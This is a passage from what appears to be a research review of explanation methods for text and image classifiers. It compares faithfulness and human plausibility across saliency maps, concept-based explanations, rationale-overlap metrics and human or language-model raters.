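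Neither reading is reliable for the selector-and-predictor systems described earlier. The selector may already have determined the label, as it did with the review of the film about Iran. It may even encode the label in the positions of the words it selects. To test whether this is possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to predict a system's labels from the pattern of highlighting alone. For film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, compared with 50% by chance. For news articles in four categories, it was right 35% to 42% of the time for three systems, compared with 25% by chance. As they say, this does not prove that the predictors used the pattern. Reviewers may put praise and complaints in different places.

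One proposal is to have the model label the full text before a selector picks some of the words. The system then checks that the model gives the same label for those words alone. If it does, readers can safely treat the selected words as evidence for the label, but not as a summary of the text.

### Folk concepts of behaviour

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, extend this analysis to other kinds of explanation. Folk concepts of behaviour are the categories that people ordinarily use to explain what someone did. In the paper's main example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Debris on the camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, and at that speed a hidden bump threw it off the road. People would understand the accident in terms of four things:

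- The internal representation is how the car's software represented the world, in this case as a road with a limit of 50 km/h.
- The representation causes are the things that led to that representation: the sign, the camera and the debris.
- The external cause is the bump, which contributed to the accident without affecting what the software represented.
- The contrast case is a situation that turned out differently, such as last week's drive with a clean camera.

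On this account, an explanation succeeds if it gives the reader a picture of the model that the model's later behaviour does not contradict. If the explanation omits one of the four components, the reader may guess it wrongly. A token attribution gives the representation causes but not the internal representation, and for text it usually does not specify the contrast case. For example, if an attribution highlights part of the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!", the reader does not learn whether the classifier responded to the country or to the type of food, so they cannot tell whether "Best Indian" or "Best fish" would have had the same effect.

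Concept-based explanations have the opposite problem, because they describe the model's internal representation but not what in the input caused it. Suppose a method reports that an image classifier called a cat a carnivore because of the concept "whiskers". The classifier may have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers, though the reader will probably assume that it detected the cat's whiskers. It would then make the same mistake with any animal in long grass. In the film example, "praise of the acting" sounds more complete than "superb", but a reader still has to guess which words activated the concept.

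Jacovi and colleagues reach these conclusions by analysing the methods with an imagined reader, so the paper shows where misunderstandings could arise but not how often they do. They propose stating all the relevant components and letting people try further inputs. A reader could then replace "Mexican" with "Indian" and see the new output instead of guessing.

### A theory of how people read heatmaps

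Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned the idea that readers project their own reasoning onto a model into a theory that makes numerical predictions. It is about saliency maps, which show an attribution by colouring each pixel or word according to its score. According to the theory, people start by assuming that the model will classify an image as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the regions they would have marked themselves for each possible label. The more closely it matches their regions for a label, the more they believe that the model chose that label:

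belief in a label after seeing the map ∝ belief before × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

Similarity is 1 if the map and the person's own marking give the same regions the same relative weight, and 0 if they do not overlap. The number λ sets how quickly a mismatch reduces belief. In another invented example, someone is 80% sure that a classifier called an image "toaster" and gives "quill" the other 20%. The saliency map has a similarity of 0.2 to what they would mark for a toaster and 0.7 to what they would mark for a quill. With λ = 4, seeing the map multiplies the odds of "quill" over "toaster" by exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4, which raises their belief in "quill" from 20% to about 65%.

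The experiment used 89 images, of which the classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each image, participants guessed whether the classifier had given the correct label or a particular wrong one. The analysis included 41 participants who saw only the images and 46 who also saw saliency maps. Another 137 people marked the regions they considered important for one of the two labels.

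The results supported all six hypotheses that the researchers had registered before collecting the data. Without saliency maps, participants expected the classifier to give the correct label 73% of the time, although it was right on only a third of the images. The maps made their predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong, and slightly less accurate when it was right. The theory predicted participants' answers better than a version that ignored the maps, one that compared them pixel by pixel, and one in which influence did not steadily decline as similarity fell.

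In a further analysis that was not preregistered, the theory's predictions for individual images correlated with participants' accuracy at 0.86. Some of this agreement arises because the theory takes its initial beliefs from the answers of the group that saw no maps. But ignoring the maps made the predictions significantly worse, so the comparison with people's own markings does improve them.

If the theory is right, people use an explanation's plausibility as a clue to what the model did. When a map would be a strange reason for "toaster", they take it as a sign that the classifier chose another label. This works well when the model's reasons for a label resemble their own, but otherwise a faithful map can mislead people or fail to help them. For 33 of the 89 images, the map made participants' predictions less accurate.

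A faithful explanation might not inform a reader, as the film classifier that responds to "plot" shows. Suppose a reader would highlight "superb" for a positive label and "dull" for a negative one, but sees only "plot" highlighted. According to the theory, their beliefs stay the same because "plot" matches neither word, even though it is the true reason for the output. However, the experiment used only images, and Yang, Folke and Shafto say the theory still needs testing on text.

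### Longer words look more important

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could read off the scores that a saliency map over text displays. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded in red, and asked them to rate how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so nothing else about a word could be a clue to its score. If people read the map correctly, only the shade should have influenced their 7,500 ratings.

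The shade had by far the largest effect, but other things also mattered. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise was probably because longer words have larger coloured boxes. Words received higher ratings in short sentences and later in the session. A word seemed less important if other words in the sentence were darker.

Participants rated strongly positive or negative words higher than their shade justified, which suggests that they were partly reporting what they themselves would have found important. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they were "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important".

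Two more studies tested for these effects in other settings. In one, 25 people rated German sentences that a model was supposedly fact-checking. In the other, 60 people rated English reviews with real scores from integrated gradients. Besides the shade, only word length had a significant effect in all three studies. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effect of word length with Shapley-based scores on sentences from Wikipedia. The effect of positive and negative words is the most relevant to plausibility, but the evidence for it is weaker. The first study found it, the study with real scores did not, and the German study did not test it.

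Schuff and colleagues also tried two remedies. Bar charts, which give every word a bar of the same width, removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted errors removed the drift over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither remedy removed most of the other effects. A better display can correct a reader's mistake about how dark a colour is, but it is less likely to change their belief that full stops do not matter.

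### Scoring only the words that carry meaning

One response is to score only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and skip full stops, articles, prepositions and conjunctions. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) does this with a method called ConceptX. The method looks up each word in ConceptNet, the database that CORIFEE-Coh also uses, and can drop words with few connections to others.

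ConceptX, a method for language models that write whole answers, scores a prompt's content words by their effect on the answer's meaning. A method that scored them by their effect on the answer's exact words would treat "I'd recommend this film" and "This film is worth seeing" as different outputs. ConceptX tries various combinations of the content words, has the model answer each altered prompt, and uses another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A word scores highly if the answers are closer in meaning to the original answer when the prompt includes that word.

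ConceptX can replace a word instead of deleting it, to avoid broken sentences. One version uses neutral substitutes from a language model, and another uses opposites. Users can also check which words push the answer towards a particular idea, such as "woman" or "harmful", instead of towards the original answer.

Amara and colleagues tested whether ConceptX could find the cause of a stereotyped answer. They added either "You are a woman" or "You are a man" to 240 instructions. With all three language models, ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases, while TokenSHAP, which computes Shapley values for all the tokens, did so in fewer than 10%. They describe this as alignment with humans, but nobody rated the explanations. The test measured whether the method ranked the gender word highly, and ConceptX had fewer words to rank.

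In another test, a language model judged the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and each method then picked the most important word in each sentence. The researchers deleted that word and measured how much the probabilities from a separate sentiment classifier changed.

| How the word was chosen | Average change, sentences judged by Gemma | Average change, sentences judged by Mistral |
|---|---|---|
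| At random | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Best version of ConceptX | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| By asking the language model GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.42 |

TokenSHAP did better with Gemma, and ConceptX did slightly better with Mistral. Amara and colleagues suggest that Gemma relies more on words such as "not" and "without", which ConceptX can overlook. But because a third model measured the change, the test measures whether a word affects the sentence's sentiment, not whether it influenced Gemma or Mistral. This may be why GPT-4o mini did best, since it could choose the word that most obviously expresses an opinion.

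A test with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers is more informative, because the researchers judged Mistral's own answers. Without a defence, 46% of the prompts succeeded. Deleting a random word reduced this to 38%, deleting TokenSHAP's top word to 31%, and deleting ConceptX's top word to 24%. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly worked about as well, at 22%.

Despite its name, ConceptX is closer to token attribution than to a concept-based explanation in the sense used here. Its "concepts" are words in the prompt, so it could highlight "superb" but not identify "praise of the acting". In the running example, it would leave out "but", which had the second-highest score in the leave-one-out attribution. The result might look more sensible to a reader but would omit part of what produced the output.

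### Training a classifier to use clearer concepts

ECO-Concept, the method introduced in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, does go beyond single words. It changes the classifier itself so that every output depends on a small set of concepts, 20 in the experiments. Nobody chooses these concepts in advance. Training has two stages:

1. The classifier learns to label texts. For each token, it computes how strongly the token activates each concept, adds up the activations for each concept, and uses only these totals to choose a label. Extra terms in the training objective reward concepts that are consistent across texts and different from one another.
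2. As described earlier, a language model sums up the passages that activate a concept most strongly. Another language model receives only the summary and marks the related words in new texts. If its markings differ from the classifier's activations, training adjusts the concept to reduce the difference, with more weight on important concepts. If the first language model finds no common meaning, training pushes the concept's activations towards zero.

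A concept scores well if a short description is enough to predict where it will be active. The language models replace human readers, and human raters largely agreed with the models' summaries. Average agreement was between 4.1 and 4.6 on a five-point scale across seven classification tasks.

ECO-Concept was about as accurate as standard classifiers. On film reviews, it and a standard classifier were both right 93.7% of the time. On restaurant reviews, which the classifiers rated from one to five stars, ECO-Concept scored 69.7% and the standard classifier 68.2%. The second stage of training made concepts clearer in most tasks and had little effect on accuracy.

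In a version of the intruder test, 42 participants looked for the one passage out of four that did not belong to a concept, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For film reviews, they found it 90% of the time with ECO-Concept's concepts and between 63% and 83% of the time with those of three other methods. ECO-Concept also had the highest accuracy in the other six tasks and the highest ratings for clarity and comprehensibility. In a smaller experiment, its explanations helped people predict the classifier's outputs.

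These results are encouraging, but only 60% to 85% of the concepts had a clear meaning, depending on the task. The classifier still uses the unclear ones, so an explanation that showed only the clear ones would be incomplete.

The design guarantees that the label depends on the concept totals, but not that a concept's description is accurate. A language model processes the whole text before the concepts are applied, so its representation of "superb" can contain information about "but" and "dull". A concept that is active on words of praise may therefore be responding to something else in the sentence. Jacovi and colleagues found this gap in concept-based explanations.

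### How many concepts people can use

Some older methods use far more than 20 concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues mention one for image classifiers that uses 1,197. To find out how many concepts people can handle, they recruited 125 crowdworkers and gave some of them explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Each explanation was a weighted sum, in which a bed might raise the score for "bedroom" and a stove might lower it. Participants marked which concepts they could see in an image, which changed the scores for four types of scene. They then guessed which scene the model had predicted. Another group saw example images of each scene instead of concepts.

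| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Accuracy of the predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column gives how often the model's output was the scene that scored highest based on the concepts participants had marked.

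When explanations had more concepts, people took longer and missed more of the concepts, but accuracy barely changed. After seeing how often explanations of each size agreed with the model, participants then said how many concepts they would prefer. About 12% chose 4 concepts, 28% chose 8, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, a limit based mostly on what people said they preferred. Nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts, and performance did not drop suddenly at 32. If anything, the results support a lower limit, since people did just as well with 8 concepts in less than half the time. The participants also had little experience of machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

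An explanation that uses few concepts is still unhelpful if they are the wrong ones. Many methods find concepts by running the model on a separate collection of images in which people have already labelled the objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with the same method but two different collections. The top concepts for an ice hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection, and "plaything" and "road" with the other. The first list is much more plausible, but the difference came from the images and labels in the two collections, not from the classifier.

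They also found that the concepts were often harder for a model to recognise than the scenes they were meant to explain. One method, for example, explained "bathroom" with "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", but a model trained to detect these objects recognised each of them less reliably than it recognised bathrooms. People would naturally give such objects as reasons, but if a model detects bathtubs less reliably than bathrooms, it probably does not identify bathrooms by looking for bathtubs.

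### Convincing concepts that do not add up

An explanation that lists concepts and their importance invites the reader to add them up. Kumar and Ahuja tested whether the sum matches the model's output. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies how strongly each concept is present by its importance for a class and adds the results:

reconstructed score for a class = sum over concepts of (presence × importance)

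Suppose "praise of the acting" has a presence of 0.9 and an importance of 2 for the class "positive", and "criticism of the plot" has a presence of 0.5 and an importance of −1. The reconstructed score is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. If the classifier's own score is 2.5 before it converts scores into probabilities, the explanation is off by 1.2. SURF averages such errors over all classes. It also converts the scores into probabilities and measures what share of the total probability the explanation assigns to the wrong classes, from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

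Kumar and Ahuja first tested the measures on a perfect explanation, which they built from the model's own final calculation. They then replaced its importance values with random numbers, and then replaced its concepts with random ones too. SURF showed no error for the perfect explanation and large errors for the random ones. Two older measures failed the test. One gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importance values because it did not take importance into account. The other trained an extra neural network to turn the concepts into outputs. In one version, this network reproduced the model's top class 97.6% of the time with random concepts and only 9.0% of the time with the correct ones.

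They then tested seven methods that find concepts in image classifiers without human labels, and concluded that none was faithful. In an object recognition test, the share of misplaced probability ranged from 0.195 for the best method to 0.932 for the worst. Five of the seven still reproduced the model's top class more than 90% of the time, so checking only the top class would have hidden the problem. If a model is 90% sure that an image shows a beaver and the explanation implies 30%, "beaver" may still come first, but 60% of the probability is in the wrong place. For a model that estimates people's ages, the best method's explanations were off by 3.7 years on average and another's by 32.6 years.

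SURF is a strict test. A method that found the right concepts but halved every importance value would rank the classes correctly and still have large errors. This strictness cannot fully explain the methods' errors, because they also ranked the classes poorly. Their highest rank correlation with the model's own ranking was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kumar and Ahuja think part of the reason is that most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, and these concepts describe other images badly.

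The methods had only five concepts per class, but some barely improved with more, and the others improved only a little further before levelling off. Kumar and Ahuja describe many of the explanations as visually compelling but did not ask people to rate them, so the study shows a lack of faithfulness without measuring plausibility. It also covers only the last layer of image classifiers, and its numbers may not apply to language models.

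### A form of explanation and a standard for judging it

It would be a mistake to treat token attribution and cognitive plausibility as rivals. Token attribution is a form of explanation, and plausibility is a standard that can apply to an explanation of any form. The film review allows plausible and implausible explanations of both kinds:

| Form | More plausible reason for "positive" | Less plausible reason for "positive" |
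|---|---|---|
| Token attribution | "superb" has the highest score | "plot" has the highest score |
| Concept-based explanation | "praise of the acting" | "mention of a plot" |

For the classifier that responds to the word "plot", the explanations in the right-hand column are the faithful ones, whichever form they take.

Concept-based explanations may still tend to be more plausible. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred them to heatmaps and example images because they resembled human reasoning. But a study that compares "praise of the acting" with a highlight on "plot" changes both the reason and the form. To test the form alone, researchers would have to give the same reason in both forms, for example by showing some people a highlight on "superb" and others the phrase "praise of the acting". They would also have to test bad reasons this way, because a fluent phrase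 might make a bad reason easier to accept, or easier to recognise as bad.

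## Measuring agreement with human reasons and ratings

Researchers can measure how plausible an explanation is by comparing it with reasons that people have already given, or by asking people to rate it. The comparison is cheaper, but ratings also work for explanations that are not made of words from the input.

### How researchers collect human rationales

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven data sets of texts with human rationales into a benchmark for comparing methods. The texts include film reviews, reports of medical trials and claims to check against a source.

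The instructions given to annotators partly determine what counts as a reason. In the e-SNLI data set, each pair of sentences is labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had to highlight at least one word in each sentence when the label was "contradicts", but could highlight words only in the second sentence when it was "neither". For a "neither" pair, an explanation that highlights words in the first sentence therefore scores lower, even if the model relied on those words.

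Annotators may also stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. In a long review labelled "positive", for example, they may mark two sentences of praise and leave a third unmarked. An explanation that picks the third sentence will score badly, although most readers would accept it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators mark all the supporting evidence in some test texts, including film reviews.

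### Scoring the overlap

In the leave-one-out example, "superb", "but" and "acting" had the highest scores in the sentence "The plot is dull but the acting is superb". Suppose an explanation highlights those three words. One annotator, Ana, marks "acting" and "superb" in the same sentence, and another, Ben, marks the phrase "but the acting is superb".

Intersection over union (IoU) compares the two sets of words:

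IoU = number of words in both sets ÷ number of words in at least one set

The explanation shares two words with Ana out of three in total, so the IoU is 2/3 = 0.67. It shares three words with Ben out of five, so the IoU is 3/5 = 0.60.

Token F1 combines precision, the share of highlighted words that the annotator also marked, with recall, the share of the annotator's words that the explanation highlighted:

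F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Against Ana's marks, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.80. Against Ben's, precision is 1 and recall is 3/5, so F1 is 0.75. For a single text, F1 gives no information beyond this IoU, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

ERASER instead uses IoU to match spans, which are unbroken stretches of marked words. A highlighted span counts as correct if its IoU with one of the annotator's spans is above 0.5, and the benchmark computes an F1 score from these matches. "Acting" and "superb" match Ana's two spans exactly and "but" matches nothing, so the span F1 is again 0.80. Ben marked a single five-word span, and each highlighted word covers only a fifth of it, so nothing matches and the span F1 is 0.

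The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses the whole ranking of words instead of a fixed number of top words. A program gradually lowers the score a word needs to count as highlighted, and records precision and recall at each step. The area is the average of these precisions, weighted by how much recall each step adds. The top-ranked word, "superb", gives a precision of 1 against Ana's marks. "But" comes next and adds no recall, and then "acting" brings the precision to 2/3. The area is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If the five words missing from the leave-one-out table all score zero, the area for Ben is 0.85.

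| Measure | Ana: "acting", "superb" | Ben: "but the acting is superb" |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Token F1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Span F1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| AUPRC | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC if every word had the same score | 0.22 | 0.56 |

The last row shows why AUPRC values for different annotators are hard to compare. Ben marked more than half the sentence, so even an uninformative explanation gets 0.56.

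Token and span scores can also differ widely on real data. *Why do you think that?* (2020) reports that, on film reviews, a method trained without human rationales scored 32.2 out of 100 on token F1 but 1.2 on span F1. A version trained with human rationales scored lower on tokens (28.5) and higher on spans (12.4), so which version looks more plausible depends on the measure.

### What a single reference answer hides

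Ana and Ben both gave sensible reasons, but their marks have an IoU of only 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57. The explanation therefore agrees with each of them better than they agree with each other. The word "but" would count as a mistake in a data set with only Ana's marks and as correct in one with only Ben's.

With Ana as the reference, the explanation could get a perfect score by leaving out "but". That would make it less informative about the classifier, because deleting "but" from the input lowered the probability of "positive" by 0.20, the second-largest drop of any word.

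DeYoung and colleagues measured how much annotators differ by comparing individual annotators with the majority. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 for fact-checking, which they describe as substantial or better. For 96 film reviews with two annotators each, it was 0.71. These annotators agreed on a core of evidence but differed about how much else to include. Individually, they marked 99% of the words in the majority's rationale, but 31% of the words they marked were not in it.

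Agreement among annotators gives a rough ceiling for overlap scores. The film annotators had an average F1 of 0.80 against the majority, so an explanation method that scored 0.80 would do about as well as a person. Reporting the score against each annotator separately would show whether a method had missed the core of the human rationale or had only drawn its boundary differently.

### Does overlap track faithfulness?

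DeYoung and colleagues warned that agreement with human rationales does not show whether a model relied on the same words. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how closely this agreement is related to the model's reliance on those words.

Their test of faithfulness keeps the fifth of the tokens that an explanation ranks highest, removes or replaces the rest, and measures how much of the model's prediction is preserved. It repeats this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the prediction than its own tokens do. In their example, a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and 0.50 when it receives no text. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so those two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the increase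 that the full text produces. If 46 of the 50 random sets preserve less, the win rate is 92%.

Basu and Chakraborty then correlated win rates with IoU on e-SNLI, for three language models and two attribution methods. The six correlations, each based on 351 to 493 examples, were between −0.02 and 0.03. With about 400 examples, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, at which overlap would account for only 2% of the variation in win rates. The study could have missed a weaker correlation, but probably not one strong enough to make overlap a useful substitute for a test of faithfulness.

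However, there is reason to expect low correlations in this experiment. The human rationales justify the correct label, so they are little help in explaining why a model chose a wrong one. In a separate test of prompts, one of the models, GPT-2, chose the correct label for only 31% to 34% of e-SNLI examples, which is no better than guessing among the three labels.

The win rate can also depend heavily on how tokens are removed. For one model on e-SNLI, attention-based explanations had a win rate of 86% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens and 43% when they replaced them with tokens from other examples. This makes the win rate a less reliable measure of faithfulness, which would partly hide any relation between faithfulness and plausibility. The correlations also compare examples within one model and method, so they do not show whether methods with more overlap on average are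 also more faithful on average.

A correlation near zero does not mean that plausible explanations are usually unfaithful. Some of the explanations Basu and Chakraborty describe were neither plausible nor faithful. For a sentence praising a film as "gorgeous, witty, seductive", a gradient method picked the word "a". Few people would accept that as a reason, and it beat none of the random sets.

### Learning to mark what people would mark

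Some researchers regard agreement with people as the better standard and train explanation methods to achieve it. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) presents ExpNet, a small neural network that predicts which words a person would mark.

ExpNet explains classifiers built on the language model BERT. BERT computes attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token. It also puts a special marker before the text and bases the label on the information gathered at that marker. BERT's last layer has twelve sets of attention weights. For each token, ExpNet takes the weight from the marker to the token and the weight from the token to the marker in all twelve sets. It uses these 24 weights to compute the probability that the token belongs to a human rationale, and it leaves BERT unchanged.

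Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of three tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film-review sentences, detecting ungrammatical sentences and detecting hate speech. The table gives token F1.

| Test task | Random marking | Best of twelve existing methods | ExpNet, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.258 | 0.350 | 0.398 ± 0.024 |
| Grammar | 0.387 | 0.356 | 0.468 ± 0.079 |
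| Hate speech | 0.293 | 0.396 | 0.473 ± 0.007 |

ExpNet came first on all three tasks, but the grammar result is weak. Random marking beat all twelve existing methods on grammar, and the lower end of ExpNet's margin, 0.389, is barely above random. The comparison also favours ExpNet because each existing method had to mark a fixed number of tokens per text, the average length of a human rationale in that data set, while ExpNet could vary the number. On a measure that uses just the ranking of tokens, ExpNet came first only for sentiment.

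Most of the training rationales were also imitations of human ones. Only the hate speech data came with rationales from people, so Mihaila had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write them for the other two tasks. ExpNet had therefore learned only from the language model's rationales when it was tested on hate speech, but it still matched people's rationales better than the existing methods did.

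Mihaila argues that alignment with human rationales is a more principled standard than the usual tests of faithfulness for high-stakes uses, where people must be able to interpret the explanation. Mihaila prefers it because those tests have serious faults. Deleting words produces unnatural sentences, the model can compensate for a missing word, and there is usually no known right answer to check the test against.

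The two win rates of 86% and 43% show that the tests of faithfulness have real faults and need improvement. Overlap with human rationales cannot replace these tests because it does not measure faithfulness. All of Mihaila's scores for explanation quality compare ExpNet with rationales, so they do not show whether BERT relied on the words that ExpNet marks. Mihaila accepts a similar limit, saying that the outputs should be understood as aligned with annotators' reasoning, not as ground truth.

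### Where readers look

Annotators have to decide what to mark, and their choices may not reflect how they read. Eye-tracking records reading directly, using a camera to measure how often and how long the reader's eyes rest on each word. Researchers can compare these measurements with a model's attribution scores, using corpora such as *EMTeC* (2024), which contains eye movements on machine-generated texts.

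Comparing a model's explanation with human eye movements mainly tests cognitive plausibility as cognitive scientists use the term. It is less informative about whether a person would accept the explanation, because people look at words for many reasons. A reader may look at a word for a long time because it is rare or because the sentence is hard to follow. According to *Bridging between Cognitive Processing Signals and Linguistic Features* (2021), the eyes' first movements over a word depend mostly on the word itself, while later ones also reflect grammar and meaning.

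Eye movements also depend on the reader's background. *Personalization of Saliency Estimation* (2017) describes recordings in which people reading in a second language paused their eyes on the text more often, and moved them in shorter jumps, than people reading in their mother tongue. Two readers could both call the film review positive because of "superb", even if the one reading in a second language had looked much longer at "plot" and "dull".

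People who give a word as a reason for a conclusion are claiming that it supports that conclusion, but they make no such claim by looking at the word. Someone reading a positive review that contains the word "dull" has to take in that word to understand the review, but would not offer it as a reason for the label "positive". Another reader might only glance at "but" and still base the whole judgement on it. *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (2022) sensibly treats eye movements and annotators' marks as separate kinds of evidence and compares both with language models.

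### Asking people to rate explanations

Ratings do not require a reference answer, because people judge the explanation itself. Researchers can also ask about several qualities at once. In the largest of three recent studies, *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026), 24 people rated explanations of image classifiers. The resulting data set, PASTA, covers 1,000 images and 20 explanation methods. Five people answered each of six questions about an explanation on a five-point scale. The total is about 633,000 ratings, all from the same 24 people, who gave about 26,000 each on average.

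The first question comes closest to cognitive plausibility because raters judge whether the explanation is consistent with how they would explain the predicted class. Other questions are about whether they trust the explanation, whether it is easy to understand, and how much it changes when someone alters the image.

Raters generally preferred heatmaps to concept-based explanations, including on the first question, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the opposite preference. The PASTA comparison is inconclusive because the heatmaps and concept-based explanations came from different classifiers, so they may have differed in the reasons they gave as well as in their form.

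In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) designed a rubric, or list of grading criteria, for explanations in ordinary language. They tested it on CUBE, a set of about 26,000 explanations that people and language models wrote for their answers to multiple-choice questions. The rubric sorts explanations into three types. A commentary states the answer and a reason for it, a justification also gives evidence, and an argument adds emotional language or qualifiers such as "undeniably".

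The rubric applies plausibility only to the evidence, which must be consistent with human reasoning and general knowledge. In one example, the question is what Jack will pick, and the answer is the cheese. An explanation can justify this answer by citing the text's statement that he enjoys mozzarella in the morning, but not by claiming that the writer is also called Jack and loves cheese for breakfast. Evaluators do not have to check whether a plausible explanation is true.

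Evaluators judge plausibility only if an explanation has passed six other criteria, including grammar, conciseness and coherence. Most of the explanations judged bad failed on those earlier criteria, and the main fault in language models' explanations was saying too much. The results therefore do not show how often long-winded explanations also contained implausible evidence.

The third study, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), involved legal experts. Namazov and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, then used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC searches for a short set of passages that is enough to produce the prediction and whose removal would change it. ISR tries several attribution methods on each text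 and keeps the result that most affects the classifier's output.

A lawyer, Expert A, also marked the relevant facts in ten cases where the court had found a violation. A second lawyer, Expert B, saw only the selected passages and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient for one. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven.

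MaRC did very well in the automatic tests of faithfulness. Its normalised scores were 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly scored tokens. These scores may overstate its faithfulness, because MaRC searches for passages that do well on almost exactly these measures. In another test, which removes the selected words and retrains the classifier, ISR did better than MaRC, though neither came first.

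Namazov and colleagues conclude that the classifier's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts. But the classifier may have used facts that a lawyer would recognise, and the methods may have displayed them badly. Expert B often rejected passages because they were unintelligible. ISR had selected fragments such as "000 . 8 . on 28", which is part of a sum of money followed by a paragraph number and the start of a date. Expert B also noted that the methods sometimes cut off important words just before or after a passage. Researchers could show the experts the complete sentences around each fragment to test whether they disagreed with the classifier's reasons or just couldn't understand the fragments.

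### How far the raters agree

In PASTA, raters agreed more about whether an explanation matched their own (weighted kappa of 0.85) than about whether it was easy to understand (0.73). Weighted kappa counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Both values probably overstate agreement because they compare one rater with the most common of the five ratings, which that rater's own answer would have helped to determine.

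Two experts applied the CUBE rubric to 920 explanations. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues report an agreement of 0.86 on the type of explanation, using a score they designed that gives partial credit when evaluators choose different types. For example, it gives 67% if one chooses "commentary" and the other "justification". The experts disagreed more often than this score suggests. One classified 221 explanations as arguments and the other 422. Given their totals for all types, they must have chosen different types for at least 206 of the 920 explanations, or 22%.

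The legal study has no comparable figure for its main result because Expert B alone gave the final verdicts. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines by working through twelve pilot decisions and discussing their disagreements. This process made the criteria clearer, but another lawyer might still have judged the 30 sets of passages differently.

### Language models in place of raters

All three studies tested whether a model could replace some of the raters. The table gives the best result for each judgement. The measures differ, so figures are comparable within a row but not between studies.

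| Study | Judgement | Measure | Agreement among people | Best model's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazmierczak and colleagues | Matches the rater's own explanation | Weighted kappa | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kazmierczak and colleagues | Easy to understand | Weighted kappa | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Galvan-Sosa and colleagues | Type of explanation | Their own score | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Namazov and colleagues | Passages are sufficient | Kappa | – | 0.40 |
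| Namazov and colleagues | Passages support a violation | Kappa | – | 0.29 |

Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a small network to predict the most common human rating of an explanation. Its input is a list of numbers that a model trained on images and text produces from the explanation. On the first question, its predictions were typically off by about one point on the five-point scale, although the researchers describe it as effectively mimicking human preferences. It is not reliable for a single explanation, but it might still be useful for comparing averages over many, where errors partly cancel out.

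The CUBE score is much higher, but a model can score well by giving nearly every explanation the same label. One language model, Command R+, labelled 894 of the 920 explanations "justification" and still scored 0.83. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues noticed this and added a second measure that penalises it. GPT-4o came first on that measure with 0.48 and Command R+ last with 0.35. The researchers then used GPT-4o to evaluate another 4,140 explanations. They had it check each criterion separately instead of giving an overall verdict, because language models tend to favour their own writing.

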